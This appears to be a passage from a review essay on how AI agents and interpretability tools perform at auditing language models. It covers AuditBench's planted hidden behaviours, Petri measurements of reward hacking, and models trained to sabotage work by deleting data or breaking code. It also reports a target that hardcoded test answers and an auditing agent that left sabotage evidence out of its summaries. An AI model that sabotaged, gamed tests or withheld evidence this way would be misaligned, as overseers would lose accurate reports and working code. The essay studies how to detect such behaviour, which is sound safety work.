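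The researchers later found a bug in their training data that had made some targets write the user's next message after their own reply. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated all the experiments. Repeating the experiments with human analysts would have required new participants.

### Skill and tool familiarity in agents

In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never called it. With such low use, the average gain across runs would understate how much a tool helps when the agent uses it. If the tool raised success by 22.5 points in the runs where the agent used it and had no effect in the others, the average gain would be 7.5 points.

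But the average did not rise at all, so the agent probably also used the tool badly. With the plain version, the agent succeeded in only about 15% of runs on the behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably revealed in document-trained models. When it had prefilling, it often supplied words that the target would probably have said anyway. Sheshadri and colleagues write in a summary of the work that agents often called even a productive tool only 5 to 10 times before returning to ordinary chat. The expert data scientists in the Titanic study similarly went back to familiar methods when SHAP puzzled them.

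The helper that wrote inputs for the scaffolded tools was also Claude Haiku 4.5, so the same model could write useful inputs when the researchers told it how. This suggests that the agent lacked familiarity with the tools more than general skill. The researchers supplied some of that familiarity by writing the helper's instructions and tuning the tools on 12 of the target models. The equivalent in a human study would be an experienced colleague who operates the tool and hands over the results.

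However, the scaffolded tools also provided much more evidence. A single call could return 100 responses, and tool outputs did not count towards the 25,000-token limit. Researchers could separate the effect of better inputs from the effect of more data by letting the agent write its own batch of 100 inputs, with and without the helper's instructions.

Some tools distracted the agent. When it read the results of the earlier audit, it probed the target only about a third as often as with chat alone, and in half of those runs it used the probes to test ideas from the audit. Most of the audit's scenarios concerned high-stakes sabotage, which had little to do with most of the hidden behaviours. Steering a model towards honesty often made it claim faults it did not have, which the agent then investigated.

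The agent also failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned only the tests' expected answers. An SAE displayed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for the difference between what a tool reveals and what an agent achieves with it. They expect the gap may narrow as agents become more capable.

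### Tools that read activations

AuditBench's planted behaviours may be unusually easy for interpretability tools to detect, because narrow training can leave distinctive traces in a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally). Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, therefore studied behaviours that nobody had planted. Their system, CHIVE, looks for odd responses to real users' prompts and edits the prompts to find the cause.

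Google's model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of the function randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. After CHIVE renamed the parameters to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the original names had apparently caused it.

To test interpretability tools, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked for the probability that the edit would substantially change the behaviour. They knew the answers because CHIVE had already run the edits. Opus saw either the transcript alone or the transcript and one of three tools, which it could call up to five times:

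- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in ordinary sentences.
- A sparse autoencoder lists the active features with short labels.

The score was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, Opus scored 0.814 with the transcript alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with the tools. The tools did not help on a second target model either.

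Karvonen and colleagues tried to rule out poor tool use as the explanation. They varied the number of calls and the amount of output per call, revised the prompts by hand, and had another model, Claude Fable 5, optimise the prompts and settings overnight. None of these changes produced a benefit. Lack of practice is therefore a less convincing explanation here than in AuditBench, although nobody trained Opus itself to use the tools.

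The natural-language autoencoder's outputs changed Opus's yes-or-no answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, usually to a prediction that the edit would have no effect. These changes lowered Opus's accuracy from 73% to 63% on true claims but raised it from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the overall effect was small.

In one case, a user asked about the goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", a name it had copied from a default setting in the description of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's output mentioned famous streamers, so Opus concluded that changing the default would make no difference. With the transcript alone, Opus had leaned towards the correct answer, that it would.

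The autoencoder's output explicitly named the cause in only 3 of 479 true claims. It contained weaker clues more often, but adding these to the transcript-based predictions changed AUROC by 0.001. This is consistent with the Pando study's proof that a tool can improve ideal predictions only by adding information the analyst lacks.

The test covered only tools that read activations. Karvonen and colleagues excluded activation patching and steering because these could come close to running the experiment whose result Opus was supposed to predict. In practice, auditors most need interpretability tools when they cannot check the answer by editing a prompt. Karvonen and colleagues also note that most of CHIVE's behaviours were simple, and that tools might work better on sophisticated ones, such as writing code to fool a grader. They still find the lack of benefit on simple behaviours discouraging.

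### The same tool with stronger and weaker agents

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the Gemma test with two other models as analysts.

| AUROC | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript alone | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

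The three agents had similar scores without tools, but the natural-language autoencoder made Gemini's score much worse and hardly affected the others' scores. An agent's skill at a task therefore does not reliably predict how a tool will affect its performance. Each agent chose which parts of the transcript to examine, so Gemini may have selected less useful outputs or interpreted similar outputs less well.

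In another experiment, they trained two target models to explain their own behaviour, then gave the same explanations to five models ranging from the small Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8. The explanations helped the weakest models predict the effects of prompt edits but made the strongest models' predictions less accurate.

Suppose, for example, that anyone who follows an explanation gets 70% of predictions right. A weak analyst who would have scored 60% gains 10 points by following it, while a strong analyst who would have scored 80% loses 10. A strong analyst can avoid the loss by recognising when the explanation is wrong. The strong models often failed to do this, and Karvonen and colleagues attribute the models' losses to confident, specific claims that were frequently false. Human experts in the SHAP studies tended to be more sceptical, so they might have lost less.

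*How good are slop vestigators* also reports better results from more capable models, in a test where agents tried to repeat a human investigation of an incident involving a swarm of AI agents. Longer time budgets helped too, and agents covered up to 51% of the human investigation's findings. However, the test measures how well agents investigate overall, not how much any particular tool helps them.

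### What an agent remembers from training

An agent with no memory of earlier runs may still have read about the target model during training. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.1 the logit lens, activation patching and a tool for viewing attention patterns, and asked it to work out what individual components of language models do. They compared its answers with those of human experts in published papers.

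One of the tasks involved sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 Small should complete with "Mary". When the researchers asked Claude about this task without any experiments, it listed the relevant components of GPT-2 Small and their functions from memory. During its investigations, it had not mentioned recognising the task.

To test whether Claude was using the tools at all, the researchers mixed the real results with randomly shuffled ones, similar to the placebo explanations in the fraud study. Accuracy changed little until shuffled results made up more than about 70% of the mixture, then fell substantially, so Claude was not relying on memory alone. The results at lower noise levels are harder to interpret, because Claude could have been filling gaps from memory or recognising the real pattern despite the noise.

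Matching the experts' conclusions is also an imperfect standard. One published paper described a component as attending to the previous token, but when Haklay and colleagues tested the component on 150 other texts, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that described the component more accurately could have lost points for disagreeing with the paper.

New target models with planted behaviours avoid this problem at first because no answers have been published. But AuditBench's models and behaviours are now public, so future agents may learn about them in training.

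### How context changes an automated audit

Researchers can also give an agent information about the target at the start of each run. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues tested this in *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) using a system called Petri. In Petri, an auditor model invents a scenario and plays the user and the environment while the target responds. A panel of three other models then scores the target's behaviour from 1 to 10.

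Some auditors received a real software codebase as inspiration for their scenarios. Others received transcripts of the target's earlier behaviour on a related benchmark, which could have given them some familiarity with the target. The average scores below are for reward hacking, which here means using unintended workarounds on impossible coding tasks. Each is based on about 20 runs.

| Auditor and target | No extra context | Codebase | Target's transcripts |
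|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

Grok 4.5's score as a target thus ranged from 1.3 to 9.1, depending on the auditor and its context. Scores rose for all four pairs when the auditors received the transcripts along with the benchmark's abstract. In a follow-up experiment, the abstract alone produced most of the increase, so seeing how that particular target behaved was not the main cause. The auditors probably learned from the abstract what kind of situation to create. Similarly, in the dog-breed study by Adebayo and colleagues, one tool became useful once people knew which shortcuts to look for.

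The increase from transcripts disappeared when Slater and colleagues used another team's description of reward hacking, but the reduction from a codebase recurred in three of the four pairs. Neither kind of context consistently affected the other two behaviours they studied, sycophancy and compliance with harmful instructions.

A higher score does not necessarily mean a more accurate audit, because nobody knew the targets' true rates of reward hacking. The codebase might have made the auditors less inventive, or it might have made the scenarios more realistic and led the targets to behave better. Context can also determine whether an agent takes part. In the tests of harmful compliance, the provider's safety filter blocked GPT-5.6 Sol's requests when it lacked the codebase, so the researchers had to drop this auditor from that analysis.

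### One experienced auditor with an agent's reports

An Anthropic experiment from January 2026 allows a direct comparison between an agent's conclusions and those of an experienced person working from the same audit. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. An automated agent tested these and two versions without this training, and produced transcripts, scores and summary reports.

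The human auditor was Sam Bowman, a co-author who does similar work when Anthropic audits its models before release. Bowman did not know which models were saboteurs but classified all five correctly within the allotted two hours. He was more than 97% confident that each of the three saboteurs was one, and he put the probability below 50% for each of the other two models.

The agent's overall summaries and average scores flagged only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had found clear evidence against the other two, and it almost always identified the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts. But it left this evidence out of the overall summaries, and averaging over thousands of transcripts meant the evidence had little effect on the scores. Bowman found this evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores, including scores for bizarre behaviour.

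The result depends on which harmless models the agent had for comparison. All five behaved worse than the production version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the saboteurs were harder to distinguish from them. Treutlein and colleagues say the agent's scores alone would have exposed all three saboteurs if the harmless models had behaved as well as the production version.

One auditor's success can show that the transcripts contained enough evidence for a skilled person to find the saboteurs in two hours. Guessing is an unlikely explanation, since five coin flips would all be right only 1 time in 32. But five correct answers are still compatible with a long-run accuracy as low as 48% for this auditor (the lower end of a 95% interval, treating the five judgements as independent). They are even weaker evidence of how other auditors would perform, since few would have had as much practice with the same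 kind of report.

Bowman did not audit comparable models without the agent's reports, so the experiment also does not measure how much the reports helped. It also does not show that a person was essential. An agent told to read the highest-scoring transcripts before writing its summary might have caught the other two saboteurs, and AuditBench suggests that such changes to an agent's procedure can make a large difference. The saboteurs did not try to hide, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well people or agents would detect subtler ones.

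### Whether the results apply to people

People and AI agents have attempted the same auditing game under different conditions. In the 2025 game, organised by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* that their agent solved the game in 13% of runs under realistic conditions. Each run used a single agent, whereas members of a human team could correct one another. Today's agents are also considerably stronger than the one tested. Neither result isolates the value of an interpretability tool.

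Results from agents could underestimate how much a tool helps people. Claude Opus 4.8 predicted Gemma's behaviour well from transcripts alone, and a person who found the transcripts harder to interpret would have more to gain from a tool. People can also practise with a tool for months, whereas these agents started each run as beginners unless their training or instructions had covered it.

The results could also overstate how useful a tool is to people. An agent receives the tool's output as text and can read thousands of words without tiring. It does not have to find the right tab in a dashboard, a difficulty that caused many of the errors in the study by Slack and colleagues. A person given 100 text completions might stop reading before reaching the useful one.

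AuditBench's 16 runs per target measure how much one model's results vary, which is like testing one person 16 times and erasing their memory each time. They don't measure how much a tool's value differs between analysts. Testing several models, as in the comparison of Gemini with Opus, helps, but it still doesn't sample people.

Agent studies are more informative about why a tool fails. If the tool's output contains almost no information beyond the transcript, as CHIVE suggests for the natural-language autoencoder, people are unlikely to benefit much either, unless they overlook things in the transcript that the tool makes obvious. If the agent neglects a useful tool, as in AuditBench, a person with good training might do much better. Researchers could use agents to screen many tools cheaply, then compare how people perform with and without the promising ones.

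People may also use agents as assistants. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) used a within-subject design to compare the work of 71 human auditors with and without help from AI agents. With this help, the average success rate of their attacks on the target rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and individual auditors tried a broader range of attacks. The gain comes from people and agents working together, so it does not show how well either would do alone.

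Tests on agents are direct evidence for an organisation that uses agents as its auditors, if it uses the same model and similar instructions. If it switches to a new model, it should again compare results with and without each tool, because the same autoencoder barely affected Opus but made Gemini much less accurate.
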